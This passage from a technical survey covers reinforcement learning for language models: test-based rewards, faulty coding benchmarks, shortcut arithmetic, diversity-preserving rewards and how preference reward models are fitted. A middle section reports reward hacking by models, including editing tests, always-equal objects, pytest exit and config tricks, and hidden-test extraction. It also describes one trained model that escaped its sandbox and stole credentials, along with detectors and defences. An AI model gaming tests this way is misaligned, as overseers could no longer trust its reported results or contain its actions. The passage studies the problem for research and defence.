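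In theory, the optimal policy at a very small β almost always writes passing programs, even if the initial policy rarely did. But training can reinforce only programs that the policy has sampled, so progress depends mainly on whether it ever samples one that passes.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested this in a controlled setting and found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that the results conflict because training redistributes probability in two stages, so a model's range can both shrink and expand.

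The dependence on difficulty also helps explain why the older code experiments don't show the crossover. In RLTF, adding the test rewards raised pass@1000 from 17.80% to 19.92%, about the same relative gain as for pass@1. That model could solve very few problems at the start, so it had plenty left to learn. RLEF's larger Llama model was much stronger before training. Training added 12.6 points when it could write three programs but only 4.2 when it could write 100, so much of the benefit was in finding solutions in fewer attempts.

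## Incomplete tests and programs written to pass them

Under a test reward, every program that passes the tests counts as correct. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by defining the reward over an "assumed ideal test suite". It requires a real suite to pass the reference solution and fail plausible wrong programs.

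The earlier exercise, returning the second-largest value in a list, shows how tests can fall short. If the tests had left out the list [5, 5, 4], the incorrect program that keeps duplicates would have passed and been rewarded in training. If the tests had called a function named second_max but the task had never mentioned that name, correct programs that used another name would have failed and been penalised. A program could also pass by containing only a table of the four test inputs and their answers, or by overwriting the test file.

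*The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats such gaming as a special case of wrongly rewarded output, separate from ordinary bugs that weak tests miss. Adding one more test input exposes the duplicates bug, but a program that overwrites the test file can pass any number of tests.

### A wrong function that passes

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found a good example in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python exercises. The task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. This shortened version keeps the mistake that ChatGPT made:

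```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line already produces the right answer. The third line turns it into a set, which has no guaranteed order, and then back into a list. For the benchmark inputs [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], the result is still [2, 3, 4]. Standard Python keeps a small set in eight slots and places each whole number by its remainder after division by eight, so 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in order. The number 8 goes into slot 0, so if both lists are [6, 8, 1], the function returns [8, 1, 6].

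The team built a tool, EvalPlus, to find such inputs. ChatGPT wrote some difficult inputs for each exercise, and a program made variants of them by changing numbers by one or dropping and repeating items. The tool then compared each program's answers with those of the reference solution. This raised the average number of tests per exercise from 9.6 to 764. Among the 26 models tested, the largest drop in pass rate was 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts counted. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, moved ahead of ChatGPT, though neither had beaten it on the original tests. The models are now out of date, but the change in ranking shows that weak tests inflate some models' scores more than others.

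### The arithmetic of shortcuts

Suppose that 10% of a policy's samples for a problem are correct and another 2% pass by a shortcut, such as a stored table of answers. Both kinds earn the same reward, so shortcuts make up 2/12, or 17%, of what training rewards. On a harder problem, with 0.1% correct and the same 2% of shortcuts, they make up 2/2.1, or 95%. In general, if a share c of samples is correct and a share s passes by a shortcut, the shortcuts' share of the rewarded samples is s/(c + s):

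| Correct samples | Shortcuts | Shortcuts among rewarded samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 2% | 17% |
| 2% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 95% |

Training therefore reinforces shortcuts most on problems where correct solutions are rare. Further training doesn't tend to correct this, because the optimal policy for a yes/no reward leaves the relative probabilities of all passing outputs unchanged. On the hardest problem in the table, a policy that learned to pass every time would still use a shortcut 95% of the time.

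Real training may do worse than this, because GRPO gives rare passes larger updates and some shortcuts work on many problems. A correct solution to one problem rarely solves another. But a command that overwrites the test file works wherever the policy can write to that file, so every hard problem reinforces it.

The table uses the same shortcut rate at every level of difficulty, which may be too pessimistic because a harder problem can also be harder to game. If the shortcut rate on the hardest problem were 0.2% instead of 2%, shortcuts would make up 67% of the rewarded samples.

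### How many tests are faulty

To create SWE-bench Verified, the set of repository issues described earlier, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. The review still missed many faults. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) covers 138 of the problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults, mostly tests that reject correct solutions.

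In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task did not specify. One set of tests imports a function named get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task did not describe. For example, one task describes a single bug in a function that finds modular roots, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs. Another 5.1% had other faults.

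The engineers examined only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% applies to those problems and not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. This selection also made the audit unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, because models would tend to pass those.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 for closer study. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This time the audit did find lenient tests. The engineers most often chose low coverage as the main fault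 for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses about unstated requirements or copied solutions may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Models can also pass by using memorized details that the task omits. In the February audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included details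 from release notes that mentioned a parameter the tests required but the task didn't mention.

Both benchmarks are evaluation sets, where faults only lead to a wrong measure of what a model can do, but the same faults in a training set would change the model. If a test rejects every legitimate solution, all the samples in a group usually fail and the computation is wasted. But if one sample passes because the model memorized the original fix or games the test, that sample gets the largest update the method allows.

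Training sets probably have at least as many faults, because they are usually larger and less closely checked, though the two audits don't measure this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) gives some direct evidence of lenient tests. It cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, a repository training system mentioned earlier, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

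### What faulty tests do to training

Zhang then examined whether weak tests harm a model trained on them. The experiment used 250 basic Python problems and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Five training runs based the reward on the problems' original tests, about three per problem, and five based it on a separate set from the EvalPlus project, about 105 per problem. Everything else was the same.

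The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but after 400 steps, the models trained with stronger tests were only 0.20 points ahead on new problems. A gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely, based on the analysis. The small gap can't be explained by the extra rewards all going to correct programs, because 48% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests were actually wrong.

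One explanation is that the wrong programs had little in common, so training had no single trick to reinforce, unlike in the example of the overwritten test file. In the largest group that Zhang examined, all 55 programs were different, and none showed signs of deliberate gaming. The original model already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, and such programs did not become more common during training. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

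*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found more damage from faulty tests. Its developers deliberately added two kinds of faulty problems to the training data. Some had tests so weak that wrong programs passed, and others had tests that the official solution failed or that nobody could verify. With either kind, training settled early on a poor policy or collapsed. The developers suspect that when tests reject correct programs, the model learns to abandon correct algorithms. The two experiments used different models and problems, so they don't contradict each other, but Zhang's reassuring result may not apply to every kind of code training.

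### Models that game their tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often finished models game their tests. They altered tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the task. The "one-off" version changes a test's expected result, for example from f(2) = 4 to f(2) = 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds the wrong one. They told models to follow the written task, leave the tests alone and stop if the two disagreed, so any pass counted as cheating.

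On 349 repository tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On 103 self-contained programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. GPT-5 once defined an object that was equal to any string, so two contradictory tests both passed. Other programs counted how often a test called them and returned a different answer on the second call.

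Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. No honest program can pass an impossible task, however easy the original, so this pattern shows only how readily models find a shortcut and does not contradict the arithmetic above. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model may need to understand a complicated project even to cheat on it, which is a reason to expect the shortcut rate to fall on harder problems, as in the 0.2% example. The experiment also puts models in an unusual position, because a programmer who finds that a test conflicts with the written task may reasonably wonder which is out of date.

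In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

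The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for the estimate. Test results can therefore become least informative on the tasks where a developer most wants to know what a model can do.

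None of this shows that training caused the cheating. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested that by training four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,461 hard competition problems. The reward came mainly from pytest, a common testing tool, which ran in the same folder as the files the model wrote. A model could exploit this in three known ways:

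- end the process with a success code before pytest records a failure
- return an object that counts as equal to everything
- add a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes

A stricter evaluator, not used for the reward, ran each solution in isolation and compared its output as text. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described all three tricks, and the pytest pass rate rose during training while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. This matches the arithmetic for problems that a model can hardly ever solve. In another version, the models had only read documents about the testing environment before this training, and all four still learned to game the tests.

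Hu and colleagues took the tricks from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic paper. They credit it with showing that reinforcement learning can lead a model to game tests using what it already knows about its testing environment. Zhang cites it as evidence that a model that learns to game tests can misbehave more broadly.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic experiment, supports the broader claim. The team trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments that they knew were vulnerable, and the model learned to game them. In simulated security evaluations, it also broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. The trained model behaved well when no grader was evident, so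 ordinary checks would have missed the problem. Because the team deliberately chose vulnerable environments, the experiment shows that gaming can lead to such behavior but doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Hidden tests and protected files

A model can't hard-code the answers to tests it can't read. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing but also lowered performance on the original tasks. When models could read the tests but not edit them, honest performance recovered. Read-only access helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It did not stop models from special-casing tests or returning objects that falsely compare as equal to the expected answer.

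Training systems can show the model some tests and hide others, as RLEF does with its public and private tests. The system also has to prevent the model's code from accessing the hidden tests, which is not easy when the system runs that code. This protection failed when GPT-5.6 Sol submissions revealed hidden tests.

The strict evaluator used by Hu and colleagues closes the three known loopholes. It never loads the model's configuration files, treats an early exit as a failure and compares text instead of relying on the program's own definition of equality. It still accepted some programs in which the Qwen models had hard-coded the test answers. Isolation protects the scoring process from interference, but a program that looks up stored answers can pass without interfering.

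### Changed instructions

Instructions can greatly change how often a trained model cheats. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 only to implement the function, pass all tests and leave the test file alone, it cheated on 92% of the conflicting programming problems. When they told it to stop and explain any flawed test, the rate fell to 1%. The same change cut o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. This suggests that some of the cheating came from an ambiguous request, since the first prompt did ask the model to pass every test.

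On repository tasks, stricter wording had much less effect, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Letting models end the task by submitting a request for human help lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but hardly changed Claude Opus 4.1's.

During training, a model can still earn reward for gaming the tests even when its instructions forbid it. Hu and colleagues found that forbidding the tricks delayed gaming and made it less common but did not prevent it. Inoculation prompting instead explicitly permits the shortcut during training and removes the permission afterwards, in the hope that the model won't treat gaming as normal behaviour. Qi and colleagues recommend it for limiting the harm from gaming that other safeguards miss.

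### Detectors

A developer can also have another model look for cheating. Two Claude models that read transcripts from ImpossibleBench caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on self-contained problems. On repository tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and the stronger Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Some of the missed programs came with plausible excuses. In one case, the task was to stop using outdated option names, but the altered test required the program to keep preferring them. The model wrote the program to pass the test and described the preference as backward compatibility, which the detector accepted.

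Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) use the model's internals to detect cheating in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. For each answer, they calculate how the model's parameters would have to change to make the reasoning behind that answer more likely, and compress the result into a short list of numbers. A program sorts these lists into two clusters, and a judge inspects 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contains the cheating.

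The team tested the gradient method on programming problems where the prompt leaked the answer. It scored about 80% on F1, a measure that combines the share of cheating caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A language model that read the written reasoning, following earlier work by Baker and colleagues, scored about 10%. The gradient method needs a mixture of honest and dishonest answers to form useful clusters, and in the team's mathematics test it became less accurate once more than 90% of the answers involved cheating. The cheating in the programming experiment consisted of using a leaked answer, so it is also unclear how well the method would recognise tampering with test files.

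Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that when a detector is part of the reward, penalising detected gaming can leave undetected gaming in place. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, a separate model that reviewed code before submission let fewer gamed programs through but sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

### More tests and better-chosen problems

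Generating tests is the natural way to catch unintentional mistakes that the existing tests miss. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) generates tests to expose the specific errors in programs that are almost correct. It then compares which faulty programs each test catches and keeps a varied set of tests.

A language model can get the expected answer for a new test wrong, and the test then rejects correct programs. Under an all-or-nothing reward, one bad test among 20 gives every correct program 0. The reward in the paper is therefore the share of tests passed, so a correct program would still get 0.95. But this again gives partial credit to wrong programs, so the choice of reward depends on which error is more common.

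*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that, on one difficult problem, generated tests reduced wrong acceptances from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also reduced the share of correct solutions that passed from 100% to 80.52%. If the first pair of figures is the share of wrong programs that pass, and 10% of a policy's samples are correct, then 65% of the rewarded programs would be wrong with the old tests and 25% with the new ones. If 90% of the samples were correct, the wrong share would fall only from 2.2% to 0.4%, and the new tests would reject nearly 18 correct programs in every 100 samples. Extra tests are therefore most valuable on hard problems, where most of the programs that pass are shortcuts or mistakes.

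Some generated tests fail for simpler reasons, such as running too slowly or using inputs that the task rules out, like a negative length. EvalPlus attaches explicit conditions to each exercise, such as n > 0, and discards any test whose input breaks them.

Developers can also check for weak tests before training begins. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. This count predicted which problems would later produce the most undeserved reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer could repair or drop those problems before training. However, the check requires a stronger set of tests, and it can find only the faults that the untrained model's programs expose.

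## Requirements that no score on a single output can state

Even a flawless set of tests scores one program at a time, so it can't check whether a hundred solutions use ten different approaches. Similarly, a score on a single text can't check a proportion, such as the requirement from Khalifa and colleagues that half of a model's texts mention a female character. They also propose a way to train for such requirements.

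### From a proportion to a bonus

Let φ(y) be 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise. The designer states the requirement as the average of φ over everything the model writes, here 0.5. Many distributions meet it, including one that writes only two sentences, each half of the time. Khalifa and colleagues choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model:

p(y) = ρ(y) · exp(λ · φ(y)) / Z.

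With several features, the exponent is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its own coefficient λ. If every requirement must hold for every text, the solution is the reference model with the failing texts removed.

Suppose that 30% of a model's biographies are about women and the designer wants 50%. The factor exp(λ) multiplies the odds that a biography is about a woman. Those odds are 3 to 7 and should be even, so exp(λ) is 7/3 and λ is 0.85. Dymetman gives the general formula for moving from a share q to a share μ:

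λ = log[μ/(1−μ)] + log[(1−q)/q].

The solution has the same form as the optimum of KL-penalised training. At β = 1, a pointwise reward that adds 0.85 for each biography about a woman can therefore bring the share of such biographies to 50%. Without the KL penalty, any positive bonus would push the share to 100%.

However, the 0.85 was calculated for one particular model. The same bonus raises the share to only 16% in a model that starts at 7.4%, and to 70% in one that is already balanced. Halving β while keeping the bonus fixed also gives 70% from the original 30%. If prompts name a profession, the same bonus might raise a 10% share to 21% for one profession and an 80% share to 90% for another.

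Korbak and colleagues, in their comparison of reward maximisation with distribution matching, write that a reward calculated on a single sequence can't define a constraint on the distribution of outputs. They are right that such a reward can't state the constraint, but it can still be used to meet it. The reward β · log[p(y)/ρ(y)] makes any target distribution p the optimum, provided that p gives every text some probability. However, the designer has to work out p first, and the reward then contains the reference model's probabilities, ρ(y).

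Preference reward models have the same limit when they score outputs one at a time. Judges who want a balanced collection have no reason to prefer a biography of a woman to an equally good one of a man. Their choices would split evenly, the two scores would be equal, and the share of biographies about women would stay at 30%. Judges would have to pick the woman's biography 70% of the time, instead of half, to produce a gap of 0.85 under the Bradley–Terry model.

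### Training towards the target

To find λ, Khalifa and colleagues sample texts from the reference model, weight each one by exp(λ · φ(y)), and adjust λ until the weighted average of φ(y) matches the requirement. They then train a policy π to approximate the resulting distribution p, weighting each sampled text in proportion to p(y)/π(y).

In the biography example, when 30% of the policy's biographies are about women, each of those gets a weight of 0.5/0.3 = 1.67, and each biography about a man gets 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. Subtracting a baseline of 1, a refinement that Korbak and colleagues added later, leaves +0.67 and −0.29. At 50%, both weights are 1 and the updates cancel out. An ordinary reward for writing about a woman would still be 1 at that point, so training would continue past the target.

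The team first tested GPT-2 on 17 pointwise conditions, which methods using ordinary rewards can also handle. Nine required a particular word, such as "Wikileaks", which GPT-2 used in about 8 of 100,000 texts. Four required a word from a topical list, and four required a classifier to give the text a particular label, such as "very positive". REINFORCE, with no KL penalty, met the conditions early in training, but the model moved very far from GPT-2 and its output lost most of its variety. The KL-penalised method of Ziegler and colleagues met the conditions slightly more often than the new method, but its output was less varied and its training was much less stable.

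For "very positive", 4,418 of 10,000 texts from the KL-penalised policy were the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!", and another 3,560 were a single other sentence. A sentiment classifier doesn't penalise either sentence, however often it occurs. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the general point that no quality measure applied to one output at a time can detect this kind of failure.

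The new method also fell short, as some of its texts still broke the conditions after 30,000 training steps. Khalifa and colleagues note that a model could easily achieve full compliance by always writing the same suitable sentence.

They then turned to proportions, using a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. The table shows three separate experiments:

| Experiment | Requirement | Target | Before | After |
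|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | About women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Professions | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Scientists, half of them women | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| | About women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

Every share moved toward its target, but the rare kinds of text stayed well below theirs. The calculation of λ may explain part of the gap. The team stopped adjusting λ once the squared error was below 0.01, which allows a single proportion to miss by up to 10 percentage points. This tolerance can't fully explain the shortfall in science text, which was 20 points.

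No reward-based method was tested on these tasks. Korbak and colleagues also left such methods out of their tests of proportions, because the objective "is not equipped to handle them". A KL-penalised run with the calculated bonus would have been a fair comparison and would have shown whether the new training method helps or only the calculation of λ does. The method still depends on a feature measured text by text. If the detector misses some biographies of women, training will aim for the wrong share.

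### Why training on rewards narrows the output

Variety is also a property of the whole set, and training can destroy it even when no one asked for a change in proportions. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the target distribution itself, where differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. If two cheerful sentences were equally likely before training and score 0.98 and 0.99, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy writes the second about 22,000 times as often. If two answers score the same but one was 100 times rarer before training, it stays 100 times rarer at every β.

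An appendix to *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-penalised optimum gives every possible output some probability, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. The proof is correct, but it holds even if an output has a probability of only one in 22,000, and users would never notice the difference between that and zero.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (*Whatever Remains Must Be True*, 2025) think the target is sound for yes/no rewards and that the problem is how distance from it is measured. KL-penalised training minimises the reverse KL, KL(π, p), which mainly penalises a policy for producing outputs that are unlikely under the target, whereas the forward KL, KL(p, π), mainly penalises it for omitting outputs that are likely under the target.

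Suppose the target divides its probability equally between two proofs, and the policy writes the second proof only once in a thousand attempts. The reverse KL is 0.69 nats and the forward KL is 2.8. If the policy instead writes the second proof once in a million attempts, the reverse KL stays at 0.69 while the forward KL rises to 6.2. Once a policy rarely writes a proof, making that proof even rarer hardly increases the reverse KL.

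The two explanations are compatible, because scores with fine gradations produce a narrow target and yes/no scores mostly don't. Dymetman, who also worked on the paper by Kruszewski and colleagues, shows the second mechanism in a toy model that generates sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last digits match. The policy generates each digit using only the previous one, so the first digit isn't available when it generates the last. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which require only copying the previous digit. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the other six valid sequences. At β = 0.1, the policy put 97% on 000 alone.

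In the toy model, the policy that minimised the forward KL instead produced valid sequences only 39% of the time, compared with 35% before training. It spread its probability over all the valid sequences but, because it could not retain the first digit, also over many invalid ones.

Kruszewski and colleagues therefore use a family of measures between the two extremes, set by a number α. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check, and tested it on 200 others. With one attempt per theorem, the model trained with GRPO and no KL penalty did much better than the starting model, but with 16 attempts the starting model did better. For one theorem, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof 16 times. With α = 0.25, close to the forward KL, the model solved more theorems in 256 attempts than under any other method,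 and it still did better than the starting model with one attempt. With α = 0.999, it matched GRPO's accuracy on single attempts, but no setting was best with both one attempt and 256.

A strong KL penalty of β = 0.1 also prevented much of the loss of variety under GRPO, so designers may not need a new method to keep some of it. The evidence comes mainly from one model and one kind of task. In a different test, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) started from a model that solved database problems in five styles. After GRPO with the usual penalty, the model answered mostly in one style, but with a forward-KL penalty it kept considerably more of the range. GX-Chen and colleagues warn against relying on the choice of penalty to keep variety, because changing the penalty also changes the target, and the new target needn't be broad.

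### Rewards that depend on the other outputs

Another approach changes the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the scores of good answers that the reference model seldom gives. For two answers to be equally likely at the optimum, the rarer one, y₂, needs an extra reward of

β · log[ρ(y₁)/ρ(y₂)].

If it was 100 times rarer and β is 0.1, the extra reward is 0.46. They report more variety with no loss of quality on language tasks and in molecule design. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the reward by the current probability of the outcome, so a common answer receives a smaller reward each time than a rare one of equal quality. This resembles the weight p(y)/π(y) in the biography experiments.

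*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the sampled outputs directly. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier identifies which of them have essentially the same meaning. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is quality multiplied by diversity. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each differs from two of the other three, so a quality of 0.9 becomes a reward of 0.6. A joke that differs from all three others and has a quality of 0.7 keeps the full 0.7, so it receives a higher reward than either of them.

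A preference reward model supplied the quality scores, one answer at a time. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's answers in AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, and how many distinct answers it gave in NoveltyBench, a test of variety:

| Model and training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, before | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO on quality | 48.7% | 2.08 |
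| GRPO on quality × diversity | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters, before | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| GRPO on quality | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| GRPO on quality × diversity | 80.4% | 4.26 |

So the preference model made the answers better but less varied, much as a classifier would. The quality gain under the combined reward is more surprising, and Li and colleagues attribute it to wider exploration during training. The variety figures deserve some caution because the team trained its classifier on the same human labels used to train NoveltyBench's classifier.

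One published example also shows a drawback of the retraining. The models were asked where to look first for a leather wallet and told to give one suggestion with no reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. The retrained model named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but added several lines of unwanted reasons each time.

### Several scores for one text

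Some sets of requirements do hold text by text, such as fluency and politeness, and the designer only has to turn several scores into one reward. A weighted sum is the obvious way. In this invented example, the last column is a threshold rule that pays the fluency score if non-toxicity is at least 0.5 and nothing otherwise:

| Text | Fluency | Non-toxicity | Sum, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Sum, weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Threshold rule |
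|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent insult | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Clumsy, polite reply | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Sharp but fair complaint | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Inoffensive word salad | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.05 |

With the larger weight on fluency, the insult scores higher than the polite reply. Reversing the weights corrects that but ranks the word salad above the complaint. Any weighted sum lets fluency offset toxicity at a fixed rate, but a designer who regards insults as unacceptable doesn't want any amount of fluency to offset them. Multiplying the scores makes the insult's reward very low (0.10) but doesn't rule it out.

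A threshold gives full reward to a reply just above it and none to a reply just below, even though the classifier's scores for the two are nearly the same. If the classifier misclassifies a dialect as abuse, the reply gets no reward, however well it is written.

None of these rules can produce a proportion, because each still assigns a fixed number to one text. But the choice between adding, multiplying and setting a threshold arises again when one of the scores measures variety. Li and colleagues multiply the two scores because their scales differ, so one could dominate a sum. A sum would also reward answers that are unusual but bad. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite training examples, uses a threshold instead. It measures variety only among rewrites that pass a check on the task, and rewards each one for how much it adds to the group's variety.

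## Ready-made scorers and preference reward models compared

Adding scores, multiplying them or setting a threshold works only if a score means the same thing for every prompt. This is true of a classifier's probability and a test result, but not of a preference reward model's score, because of how developers fit the model.

### How choices become scores

The training data consists of prompts, each with two outputs and a judge's choice between them. Fitting the reward model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores sets the odds of each choice. In the standard recipe, as Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, training minimises this loss for a chosen output y₁ and a rejected output y₂:

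−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

If the model scores the chosen output 0.5 and the rejected one 1.5, it gives the judge's choice a probability of only 27%, and the loss is 1.31. The update raises the chosen output's score and lowers the rejected one's, each with a strength of 0.73, the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. Once the chosen output leads by 2 points, the model gives the judge's choice a probability of 88%, the loss is 0.13 and the strength of the update falls to 0.12.

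Ziegler and colleagues used a generalization of the Bradley–Terry model from two options to four, in which the probability of choosing output b is e^r(b) divided by the sum of e^r over all four outputs. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the first output a 61% chance of being chosen.

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and here only between outputs for the same prompt. A reward model could therefore score every answer about cooking 10 points higher than every answer about chess and fit the choices just as well. A score of 1.5 might belong to the best answer to one prompt and the worst answer to another. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had to allow for this when inspecting their reward models, so they subtracted the score of each prompt's ideal answer from the scores of the other answers before plotting them.

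A designer needs a reward with a zero point to decide whether the best of 16 answers is good enough to show a user, or to add a fixed penalty, though training with a KL penalty doesn't require one. Ziegler and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. This was a penalty only because they had normalised the reward model's scores. Even then, −1 could be a fairly good score for an excerpt whose continuations all score low.

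A classifier trained on labelled examples has a built-in boundary, and so does a test, though the boundary may be in the wrong place, as the toxicity scores and faulty tests showed. A comparison has no such boundary, so it produces a winner even when both replies are dangerous. So it makes sense that *DeepSeek-R1* uses labels for safety and comparisons for helpfulness.

### Ratings and comparisons

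Ziegler and colleagues first asked people to rate texts from 1 to 10, which gives scores on a fixed scale. In principle, these ratings carry more information than choices between texts. Picking the best of four texts gives at most 2 bits, while rating all four could give 13.

Two good labellers often ranked texts similarly but used the scale differently. If one gives three texts 5, 7 and 9 and the other gives them 2, 3 and 6, they agree on the order, but the first labeller's mark for the worst text is nearly as high as the second's mark for the best. Marks also drifted during training as labellers adjusted to what the changing policy wrote, so the same text might earn 7 at the start and 5 later. Quality control was also harder, because when most marks were 7 or 8, a labeller could enter those numbers without reading and still pass the checks.

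A comparison largely avoids the problems of scale and drift, because one person judges all the options at once. In tests with synthetic tasks, Ziegler and colleagues found comparisons almost as useful as numerical scores. But comparing the policy's current outputs with each other can't show whether they are better than last week's, so the team kept mixing two outputs from the reference model with two from the current policy and counted how often the policy won.

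Ratings work better when written instructions define each number. Mu and colleagues asked annotators to rate replies to dangerous requests from 1 to 7, with 7 for a perfect refusal and 1 for forbidden content. The annotators had months of practice with similar instructions. Even so, the team used the ratings only to rank the replies.

### What choices capture

The argument for learning from human choices is that people can recognise a good answer even when they can't write a check for it. A sentiment classifier didn't fully capture what readers meant by a happy story, so they preferred the policy trained on human choices 77% of the time.

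Results from the stages of DeepSeek-R1's training suggest the same for general requests. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard measure how often a judge model prefers the model's answers, and IF-Eval measures how often it follows instructions that a program can check.

| After this stage | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a small set of reasoning examples | 50.1% | 77.0% | 71.7% |
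| Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 55.8% | 73.2% | 72.0% |
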